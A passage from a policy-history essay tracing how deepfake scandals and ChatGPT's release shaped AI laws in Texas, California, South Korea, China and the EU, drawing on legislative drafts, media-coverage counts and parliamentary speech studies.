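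The Texas House passed Hughes's bill by 144 votes to none on the day the clip appeared, according to LegiScan's *TX SB751* (2019), so the clip cannot explain the Texas law, which took effect that September. Hughes's first draft covered only videos made with AI, but the final law covers any video made to deceive that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened.

The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes on June 13, three weeks after the clip. Its chairman warned that such videos could disrupt a presidential campaign (Associated Press, *Lawmakers say doctored videos pose national security threat*, 2019). Congress did not restrict deepfakes, but that December it asked for intelligence reports on foreign use of them and authorised a prize for detection research.

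California did respond to the video. On June 24, Assemblyman Marc Berman unveiled a bill against deceptive media in elections and said it would apply to the Pelosi clip, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *California lawmaker targets fake candidate videos after doctored Pelosi footage* (2019). He had no deepfake bill pending, so he replaced the text of a voter registration bill he had introduced in February and kept its number. The governor signed the new version, AB 730, on October 3, a little over four months after the clip appeared.

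AB 730 forbids people to distribute materially deceptive audio, images or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election, if they act with malice and intend to hurt the candidate or deceive voters. The ban doesn't apply if they label the material as manipulated. Unlike the Texas law, AB 730 covers still images and audio as well as video. It also covers crude edits, probably because of the Pelosi clip. But it would not have applied to the clip when it appeared, because Pelosi's next election was more than nine months away.

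The idea also had precedents. The California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *AB 730* (2019) describes a 1998 state law on doctored campaign photographs, which AB 730 replaced. That earlier law was itself a response to a 1997 brochure in which a candidate in Illinois put his face over someone else's, so that he seemed to have attended a bill signing. In 2018 the committee had also heard a former White House official recommend that candidates promise not to use deepfakes. In February 2019 another assemblyman, Tim Grayson, had introduced AB 1280, a bill to make it a crime to use deepfakes to deceive voters within 60 days of an election. Still, Berman unveiled his own bill only after the clip appeared, and AB 730 is the American law that can most plausibly be traced to a single event.

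Free-speech objections narrowed the bill. Berman's June draft would have let any registered voter ask a court to stop a video, but the final law gives this right only to the candidate shown. The candidate must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the distributor knew the material was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The law exempts satire and broadcasters paid to run an advertisement, and it leaves social media companies' federal immunity intact. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union of California complained that the bill was least likely to apply where voters were most likely to see deepfakes. The criticism was fair, since the Pelosi clip had spread mostly on social media.

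Berman also sponsored AB 602, which lets people shown in fake sex videos sue those who make or knowingly share them. The legislature passed it in response to accumulating abuse rather than one video. It set AB 730 to lapse on January 1, 2023, but gave AB 602 no expiry date (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn*, 2019).

The legislature extended AB 730 in 2022 and again in September 2026, and the law now runs until January 1, 2031, under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026). It therefore formally passes the last of the four questions, but its effect is doubtful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 972* (2022) reported that staff knew of no case brought under the law in its first two and a half years. The one sign of influence they found was that a deepfake app called Impressions had withdrawn its Donald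 Trump face before the 2020 election, partly because of AB 730. A law can deter people without producing any cases, but there is little evidence that this one did.

The Texas law has also survived, though less securely. The state's highest criminal court struck down a neighbouring clause that made it a crime to disguise who had sent a campaign message. According to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment*, the defendant had argued that the clause regulated core political speech and was too broad. Somebody charged under the deepfake clause could make a similar argument. That clause was still in the code in 2025, when a bill proposed to remove its 30-day limit.

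The Texas Tribune's *AI enters the race* (2026) nevertheless called AI in the state's political advertising a free-for-all, after a bill to require disclosure stalled in the state Senate. In January 2026, for example, Senator John Cornyn's campaign posted an unlabelled AI video that showed a rival as a "show dog". The video appeared about six weeks before the primary, outside the law's 30-day window, and a prosecutor would also have to prove that the campaign meant to deceive.

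Federal courts have blocked parts of California's stricter 2024 election deepfake laws. The Senate committee that reviewed AB 730 in June 2026 saw no reason to think the rulings endangered it. AB 730's narrow scope makes it weak, but has probably also helped it last.

### The Nth Room case in South Korea

The Nth Room case was a far worse scandal than the Pelosi video, but it was not mainly about AI, since most of the images were real. Between 2018 and 2020, the operators of chat rooms on the messaging service Telegram blackmailed women and girls into sending sexual images of themselves, and some sold access to the images. Police initially counted at least 74 victims of one operator, Cho Ju-bin, including 16 minors. Other Telegram rooms traded fake sexual images of women the members knew.

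Two student journalists had exposed the rooms in 2019. In February 2020 a petition to the National Assembly gathered the 100,000 signatures needed to make a committee consider it. It asked for international police cooperation, a specialised investigation unit and tougher sentencing. The Assembly was then considering several bills on sexual deepfakes, and it merged the petition into them. On March 5 it passed a new Article 14-2 of the country's special law on sexual crimes.

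The article made it a crime to produce or distribute fake sexual images of a person against their will, with up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (then about $42,000). People who distributed them online for profit could get seven years. The previous law on illegal filming covered only images of the victim's actual body, so prosecutors had to rely on weaker offences such as obscenity. The new provision took effect on June 25, 2020.

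The vote on the provision took place eleven days before police arrested Cho on March 16, so the public outrage over him could not have caused it. After his arrest, more than two million people signed a petition for his name to be made public. This anger led to laws, passed in April and May, that punished people for possessing or watching illegally filmed sexual images and raised the age of consent from 13 to 16.

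The earlier exposure of the Telegram rooms probably helped the deepfake bills pass. If so, a scandal about blackmail and real images led to a law about fake ones because that was the proposal ready to pass. This is what one would expect from Birkland's account of the September 11 attacks. Campaigners against the rooms complained at the time that the Assembly had ignored most of what they asked for.

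Article 14-2 passes on all four questions, because attention had risen, bills existed, the Assembly acted quickly and the provision remains in force. It also had a serious gap, because prosecutors had to show that the maker of an image intended to distribute it, and possessing or viewing one was not a crime until the Assembly changed the law after the scandals of 2024.

### The European Union's disclosure duty

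The European Commission covered deepfakes in a small part of its proposal for a general AI law, the AI Act, published on April 21, 2021. Under Article 52, anyone who used an AI system to make image, audio or video content that resembled real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic would have to disclose that it was artificial. The proposal made exceptions for law enforcement and for free expression, the arts and research.

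This duty followed no particular scandal. Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI when she became the Commission's president in 2019, and the Commission had consulted on it in 2020. By then deepfakes were a familiar example of deception, and labelling them was a fairly easy remedy. Labels work much better against political deception than against sexual abuse, because a woman in a fake pornographic video suffers much of the same humiliation even if it is labelled as fake. The duty also falls outside the two-year limit, because the EU did not adopt the Act until 2024, more than two years after any of the early deepfakes.

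### ZAO and China's rules on "deep synthesis"

The dating-app company Momo launched ZAO, a Chinese app that put a user's face into clips of celebrities, on August 30, 2019, and it topped the chart of free apps within two days, according to Zhang (2019), in *Chinese Celeb Deepfake App Zao Changes Rules*. Users soon noticed that the app's terms gave the company sweeping rights over their pictures, and Momo changed the terms. Within days of the launch, the industry ministry summoned Momo and told it to collect data lawfully, review its user agreements and protect personal information better, as China Daily's *Experts* (2019) reported.

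On November 18, eleven weeks after the launch, China's internet regulator, culture ministry and broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video. The rules, which took effect on January 1, 2020, banned the use of AI to make or spread fake news and required clear labels on AI-made material. Services also had to check users' identities and refute rumours spread with synthetic video. Reuters' *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (2019) reported that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had specifically mentioned deepfakes.

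ZAO may have sped up these rules, as their timing suggests, but it did not give regulators the idea. The rules dealt mostly with false news, an older concern of the Chinese authorities, whereas ZAO's users were worried about what a company might do with their faces. Legislators had also drafted a ban on using technology to fake someone's likeness before ZAO existed. It appeared in an April 2019 draft of China's Civil Code and became law the following year.

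The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes a gradual process instead. Face-swap videos caught the public's attention and led regulators to consider the threat, and the concern then moved through the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020. Regulators adopted stopgap measures for particular uses while they asked policy analysts and technical organisations to study broader ones. Companies lobbied officials and persuaded them to replace the ominous word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". The Carnegie Endowment adds that Chinese academics, journalists and companies followed foreign debates closely, including discussion of *BuzzFeed News*'s deepfake videos. The best known of these, from 2018, had Barack Obama appear to warn viewers about deepfakes, so a demonstration designed as a warning did reach the Chinese debate, as one of many influences.

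The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of the broader rules on January 28, 2022. It issued the final version with the industry and public security ministries on November 25, and they took effect on January 10, 2023. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) cover any online service that uses deep learning or similar methods to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The main duties are these:

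- Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number, before letting them publish anything.
- They must review both what users put in and what the system produces, keep logs, and report illegal content to the authorities.
- They must put a technical mark on everything users generate, and a conspicuous label on anything that might mislead the public, such as face swaps, imitated voices and text from chatbots. Nobody may remove the labels.
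- Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt their users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent.
- Providers and their technical suppliers must carry out security assessments of tools that generate faces or voices, or anything that might affect national security or the nation's image.
- Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register with the authorities, and must pass a further assessment before they add new functions of this kind.
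- App stores must check that services have done all this, and take action against those that have not.

Officials can order a service to stop registering users until it fixes a serious risk. Many of these duties serve censorship as much as safety, and the same article that forbids fake news also forbids harming the image of the nation. But the labels, the consent rule and the security assessments would protect people even in a country with a free press. The consent rule only requires a provider to prompt its users to get consent, not to check that they did.

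The Deep Synthesis Provisions came more than three years after ZAO, which is outside the two-year limit for counting them as a response to it. A slow build-up of cases explains them better. By 2022 the authorities also had three years' experience with the narrower video rules, and a 2021 personal information law on which to base the consent requirement.

ChatGPT did not influence the deep synthesis provisions, because OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, five days after the Chinese agencies issued the final text. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT soon made the provisions obsolete. He points out that the Cyberspace Administration wrote separate measures for generative AI in 2023 and, correctly, that hardly anyone outside China uses the term "deep synthesis". However, the provisions expressly cover question-and-answer dialogue, so a Chinese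 company that wanted to launch a rival to ChatGPT already had to verify its users, screen its output and label its text.

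## How much attention ChatGPT drew and how long it lasted

Attention to AI clearly rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the answer to the first of the four questions is yes. Popular news sites published about six times as many articles on AI in the six months after the release as in the six months before. By early 2025, coverage of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, had fallen by almost half. But legislators were talking about AI more in early 2026 than in 2023. Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public alarm rises quickly and then fades, fits the news better than parliaments.

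### News coverage

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription. Eight were American, five British and five Indian. They used Google to find what each site had published about AI, ChatGPT or machine learning between May 31, 2022 and May 31, 2023. After removing duplicates and pages whose text did not mention AI, they had 5,846 articles. The monthly average rose from 132 before ChatGPT's release to 842 after it. (The abstract calls the rise tenfold, but these averages show a little over sixfold.)

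Much of the new coverage was about AI in general. At most of the sites, between a quarter and half of the later articles didn't mention ChatGPT. The average article also mentioned AI 11.8 times, up from 8.8, so AI was probably the main subject more often.

The sixfold figure may be too high because, as Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge, Google seems to favour recent pages. For example, only about 1% of the Fox News articles in their collection came from before the release, which may be due as much to the search engine as to Fox News's coverage.

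The share of articles that referred to danger or risk also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%, according to software the researchers used to label the kind of situation each sentence described. Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger, half of them from before the release. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Some of this increase concerned particular abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, but the share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also rose, from roughly 15% to 29%. Under Birkland's theory, threats that vague are a weak basis for a campaign.

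These data end in May 2023, too early to show whether attention faded. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) covered a longer period in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a joint publication of the European Commission's research service and the European Parliament. They counted articles on generative AI from news sites around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. Mainstream sites published fewer than 1,000 a month throughout 2022. By June 2023 the monthly number had risen twelvefold, and by March 2025 it had nearly halved.

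This is the best evidence that attention to ChatGPT and its rivals faded, but coverage did not return to its starting level. The series contains 293,729 mainstream articles, an average of more than 9,000 a month from January 2023 onwards. Half that number would still be several times the 2022 level. Some of the fall may also be due to journalists dropping the word "generative" once readers took for granted that AI could produce text.

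Even at the peak of attention in 2023, much of the press was excited about a product, whereas the public in Downs's cycle is alarmed. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues classed less than 30% of mainstream articles as negative, and positive articles were the largest group throughout. Ryazanov and colleagues found a more worried tone, but the two findings are compatible because Ryazanov's two-thirds figure applies only to sentences already chosen for mentioning danger.

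### Parliaments and Congress

For *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The sample includes the United States and 17 European Union members, but not China, South Korea or the European Parliament. They searched the speeches in each language for words related to AI, automation and algorithms, then used a language model to identify which matching speeches connected the technology to work. The model's classifications matched a human coder's in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

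Speeches that matched the search rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. The share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19% to 0.57%, and this increase accounts for around 60% of the overall growth in the share of speeches about AI.

Parliaments gave AI more time after 2023, as it became connected to an issue they already cared about, people's jobs. Under a simple version of Downs's cycle, the concern set off by ChatGPT would instead have peaked in 2023 and soon died away. The growth in attention may not be a delayed effect of ChatGPT, because by 2026 three more years of new models had come out and many more voters were using them at work.

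Even in 2026, only about one in 60 speeches mentioned AI, including those that mentioned it just in passing. The 2026 figures cover only four months, and the series has no baseline from before ChatGPT.

Other counts partly fill that gap. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), a chapter of Stanford University's annual AI Index, counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. They rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, more than nine times the 2016 level. The newest edition of the chapter, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), counted 18 witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The witness numbers look more like a spike than the parliamentary speeches do, but Congress still heard more than five times as many witnesses in 2025 as in the year before ChatGPT took off.

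The mix of witnesses also changed as AI rose up the agenda. Companies supplied 13% of witnesses in the Congress of 2017–2018 and 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, becoming the largest single group. The share from universities fell from 26% to 15%. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, by contrast, oil companies lost influence in Congress.

The growing discussion of AI also included more calls to promote the technology than to restrict it, at least in speeches about work. Of the responses to AI's effects on work that speakers in Chueri and Törnberg's sample proposed, 55.2% involved investment or help with adoption, 21.8% regulation and restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation for workers. The largest topic within regulation was copyright and the protection of creative industries. Only radical-left parties mostly favoured restriction, and governing parties were keener on adoption than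 the opposition. Chueri and Törnberg did not analyse what legislators said in AI speeches unrelated to work, which still made up two-thirds of the total in 2026 and could include debates about dangerous models.

### What Europeans talked about, and who did the talking

The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT arrived, and it later added rules for general-purpose models to the Act. Two studies of how Europeans discussed AI in this period seem to disagree. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) examined how talk of risk shifted in EU policy documents and news articles, using software to find patterns and then reading the texts closely. The texts date from 2020 to 2024, according to Aalto University's *Corpora of AI discourse 2020-2024*. The discussion emphasised cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education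 about AI, and the consequences of large-scale risks.

CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, which found that the Parliament's documents described AI in much the same way between 2020 and 2024. They continued to present AI as having great potential and being controllable by governments, and to call for coordinated European rules. Even ChatGPT had little effect on these descriptions.

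Both studies can be right, because they used different texts and a legislature can add new risks to its list without changing its basic view of the technology. But if Goldmann and Plümer are right, the Parliament already thought AI needed regulation (a "solution" in Kingdon's terms), so ChatGPT did not persuade it of that.

National politicians were sometimes much quieter. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion articles about AI. Of 318 articles that mentioned AI, only 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10, while academics and companies wrote the other four together. The number of articles grew quickly from January 2023, especially those about near-term risks such as biased facial recognition.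 Politicians wrote none of the 11 articles on long-term or existential risk, and most of their articles made no argument about risk.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite led the debate, which they contrast with Sweden's tradition of parties leading public opinion. They call their findings preliminary, and 74 articles is a small sample. Opinion pages also suit professors, whereas politicians have other outlets, such as parliament, interviews and party programmes. Swedish politicians may also have had less to say because the main decisions on AI were being made in Brussels. Still, the study suggests that politicians don't automatically develop positions on the less familiar risks when public interest surges.

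### Polls and counts of laws

People remained aware of AI after news coverage fell. The share of American adults who said they had heard "a lot" about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center surveys in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). These surveys measure familiarity, which can keep growing after coverage falls. In another 2025 survey, covering all 50 states, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure.

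The table compares trust in government with the number of national laws on AI. For the trust figures, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries in spring 2025 whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI counted the laws.

| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI, 2025 | AI-related national laws passed, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 25 |
| South Korea | 46% | 17 |
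| Germany | 49% | 5 |
| France | 42% | 10 |
| China | no figure | 1 |

The United States had the lowest trust of any country in the poll and the most laws. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the count doesn't measure what the laws do. It treats major and minor acts as equal and includes laws that mainly promote AI. It also leaves out agency rules such as the deep synthesis provisions, which make up most of what China has done. It counts only national laws, so it has no separate figure for the European Union, whose AI Act applies in both Germany and France.

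American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020. Federal regulations on AI rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, but the number of regulations can rise while the rules get weaker. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of those 58 while it was loosening federal policy, which included revoking President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

Public opinion in the four jurisdictions does not clearly favour regulation either. In an Ipsos poll for Google that Stanford HAI also reports, 70% of respondents in South Korea, 65% in France, 63% in Germany and 53% in the United States thought it more important to advance science and medicine through AI than to protect affected industries through regulation. The poll did not cover China, but people there were among the most excited about AI in the 2025 survey. Respondents to the Ipsos poll might have answered differently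 if the alternative had been preventing accidents rather than protecting industries.

### Whether public attention moves legislators

This attention matters for policy only if legislators notice what the public notices. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether they do in the United States, using data from January 2017 to December 2019, well before ChatGPT. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used keyword lists to mark whether each one discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and compared the weekly totals, allowing for the trends in each series.

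When the public's tweets about AI rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually varied), Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets that week, 22.4% above its average of 6.7. The increase was 20.2% for tweets about innovation, 13.1% for ethics and 3.7% for international competition, but the last two were not statistically significant. Congress's tweets had hardly any effect on the public's. A second model, which included the newspaper and looked at effects over the following weeks, gave much the same results.

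Schiff concludes that the public leads legislators on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on its social and ethical implications. The conclusion about ethics is less well supported, because members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on AI ethics and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The lead on general and economic topics doesn't establish cause, since a news event could have prompted both groups to tweet and Schiff did not control for such events. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical of the public. Only 5% of their tweets mentioned ethics, while 19% mentioned innovation.

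Congress did become interested in ethics. The share of its AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost none at the start of 2017 to about half by the end of 2019. This interest probably came from somewhere other than the general public, perhaps from researchers and campaign groups.

Evidence from after ChatGPT's release partly supports Schiff's result. Legislators in Chueri and Törnberg's sample increasingly discussed AI in relation to work and mostly proposed investing in it, which suggests that they still respond most readily to its economic side. But more Americans now fear too little regulation of AI than too much, so public opinion may have changed since 2019. None of the later studies tests whether legislators follow the public or the public follows legislators, so Schiff's result may not hold for the years in which most AI laws have passed.

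## The European Union: ChatGPT and the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Member governments gave the law their final approval in May 2024, almost eighteen months after the release. By then it contained binding rules, absent from the proposal, for general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT). Drafts survive from most of the stages in between, so readers can check which rules predate ChatGPT. The EU had planned some rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, but it added those aimed at the most powerful models only afterwards.

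### Drafts from before ChatGPT

An EU law of this kind starts as a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member governments, each adopt a position, and the three institutions then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the state holding it writes the Council's compromise texts.

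The Commission's proposal regulated AI by its use. A system for screening job applicants would have faced strict requirements, because it could do serious harm, while a spam filter would have faced none. A model that could do both tasks and thousands of others did not fit this scheme. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and others warned of this gap in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk is the institute's head of European policy and helped shape the Act's later rules on general-purpose models.

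The Council first responded by proposing to write the gap into the law. On November 29, 2021, the Slovenian presidency circulated a text with a new Article 52a, which would have kept general-purpose systems outside the Act unless somebody combined them with a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Uuk describes this text as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, though the treatment it proposed was an exemption.

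France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. Its text of May 13 deleted Article 52a and extended the Act to general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Providers of these systems would have had some of the same duties as providers of high-risk systems. France justified this as a fair sharing of responsibility. For example, a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model may have no way to test or repair that model.

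The governments' ambassadors in Brussels approved the Council's position on November 18, 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. Ministers adopted it unchanged on December 6, six days after the release. It is therefore the best record of what governments wanted before ChatGPT. They wanted general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, good data, documentation and cybersecurity.

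Two provisions weakened these requirements. The first would have delayed them until the Commission decided how to adapt them, which it had to do within eighteen months of the law's entry into force. The second would have let providers avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complains in its investigation *Byte by byte* that the Council left the hard questions to the Commission after intense pressure from large technology companies.

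### What changed in 2023

Members of the Parliament had debated general-purpose AI since at least the summer of 2022 but had not settled their position when ChatGPT appeared. By March 2023 the two lead members on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed classifying systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

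The Parliament then dropped the idea of treating general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. Its position of June 14, 2023 set different duties for different kinds of model. A new Article 28b covered "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of models that generate content would also have had to disclose that the content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

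In October 2023 the trilogue negotiators considered a top tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors. The final Act kept the top tier but dropped the compulsory independent audits, and it replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". The table compares what the main texts would have required of developers of these models.

| Text | General-purpose AI covered | Main duties |
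|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No separate category | None specific to general-purpose AI |
| Council position, December 2022 | Systems that might serve high-risk purposes, unless the provider ruled these out | High-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Foundation models, whatever their use | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks; extra disclosure for generative models |
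| Final Act, 2024 | All general-purpose models, with a higher tier for those that pose "systemic risk" | For all: documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training content. For the higher tier: testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of society-wide harm, such as from large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. The threshold is easy to check, at least for the company that trained the model, but it measures computation rather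 than danger, and better training methods can make a smaller model just as capable. The model behind the original ChatGPT probably fell below the threshold.

Under the Act, providers of free and open-source models have only the copyright and training-summary duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The final Act is stricter than the Council's text in some respects and looser in others. The Council would have required risk management for any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk purpose, however small the model, while the Act requires it only in the top tier. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights similarly criticized the Parliament's version as much less broad than the earlier work on general-purpose systems. The final duties, however, apply directly, and no provider can avoid them by adding a sentence to its instructions.

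### Resistance from companies, France, Germany and Italy

ChatGPT also drew more lobbyists to the Act. Members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings about AI from January to mid-October 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Companies and trade associations attended 185 of these, about two-thirds, up from 56% in 2019–2022. The busiest month was March, when members were discussing whether to class ChatGPT as high-risk. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry. AI companies had no disaster to answer for, unlike the oil companies after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and legislators needed them to explain the product.

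OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but he later withdrew the threat. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models in high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not yet on the market. The final Act exempts models that companies use only for research and development before release. This exemption became important in 2026.

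The most serious threat to the rules came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed a joint alternative. The proposal angered members of the Parliament, one of whom called it "a declaration of war", according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag* (2023). The three governments wanted to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. GZERO Media reported that developers would have had to publish information about their safety tests but would have faced no penalties at first. Spain, which then held the presidency, proposed a compromise, but the three governments did not support that either, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

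This was a striking change for France, which had drafted the Council's first duties for general-purpose systems only eighteen months earlier. Since then, the French start-up Mistral AI had been founded, in spring 2023, and had raised €105 million within weeks. The French government hoped it would build a European ChatGPT. One of Mistral's advisers, the former digital minister Cédric O, campaigned against the rules. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which raised $500 million that year. ChatGPT's success probably helped both companies find investors, so it strengthened opposition to regulation as well as demand for it. In Downs's issue-attention cycle, this is the stage at which people realise what they would have to give up for a solution.

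Negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after 36 hours of talks (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Before the deal, Corporate Europe Observatory thought that lobbying had largely prevented the rules that were needed. Lobbying did weaken the rules, but the three governments failed to replace them with duties that carried no penalties.

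### Did ChatGPT rewrite the law?

Many people at the time thought ChatGPT had changed the EU's plans for regulating AI. Volpicelli (2023) wrote in Politico's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot was sending European rulemakers "back to the drawing board". Gstrein and colleagues say that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe's first AI rules* reported that lawmakers had "hurriedly included" provisions for such systems.

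Uuk calls this story incomplete. He argues that ChatGPT made the gap in the Commission's proposal "politically impossible to ignore" but did not reveal it. He has an interest in this version, since his institute gave one of the early warnings, but the dated drafts support him on the order of events. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, also supports that order in *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date*, a reply to Politico which pointed out that governments were debating how to treat such systems before ChatGPT's release.

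The two accounts are compatible if the decision to regulate general-purpose AI is separated from the rules that resulted. The Council had made that decision by November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have caused it. But no earlier draft set rules for models regardless of their use, singled out the most powerful models, or required their developers to report serious incidents. Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably have adopted something like the Council's text, which left the details to the Commission and let providers easily avoid its requirements. Given its debates in 2022, the Parliament might have insisted on more, but there is no way to know how much.

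The difference should not be attributed to ChatGPT alone. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training even more powerful systems. Negotiators did not take up the top tier until that October. By then they were responding to almost a year of new models and warnings, so ChatGPT's effect cannot be isolated.

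By the two-year standard, the EU still adopted binding safety rules soon after a demonstration without obvious victims, which South Korea had not done after AlphaGo. The main difference was that the EU already had a suitable bill halfway through its legislature. Supporters of stricter rules had to win an amendment, which is much easier than starting a law and getting it through three institutions. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, those supporters would have had to reopen a finished Act.

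### Italy's temporary block

The fastest binding response in Europe came from Italy's data protection authority, which acted under existing law. On March 31, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it announced an order that stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT there.

The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages. A fault on March 20 had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and restored the service on April 28. In December 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

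South Korea's privacy regulator had dealt with the chatbot Lee Luda in much the same way two years earlier. But data protection law covers only some of AI's dangers. The Italian authority could ask where OpenAI got its training data, but it had no similar power to demand tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and the EU left the details to a Code of Practice. Until European standards bodies have written technical standards, companies can use the Code to show that they comply. Almost a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting, and the Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

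Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties and prove its compliance some other way. More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared the Code's four drafts in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, an analysis for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They concluded that the drafters had made significant concessions, mostly in the last few months. For example, the final version dropped whistleblower protections. But they welcomed the removal of a ranking that had made some systemic risks optional. The final version also kept outside evaluations for new models, except those "similarly safe" to models that already comply.

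Developers have to give regulators a full report on a model only when they release it. Torchio and Goodger's main warning was that this might be too late, because the Code contained no measures aimed at models still inside the company. Ten months later, the first major incidents under the Act involved models in internal testing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

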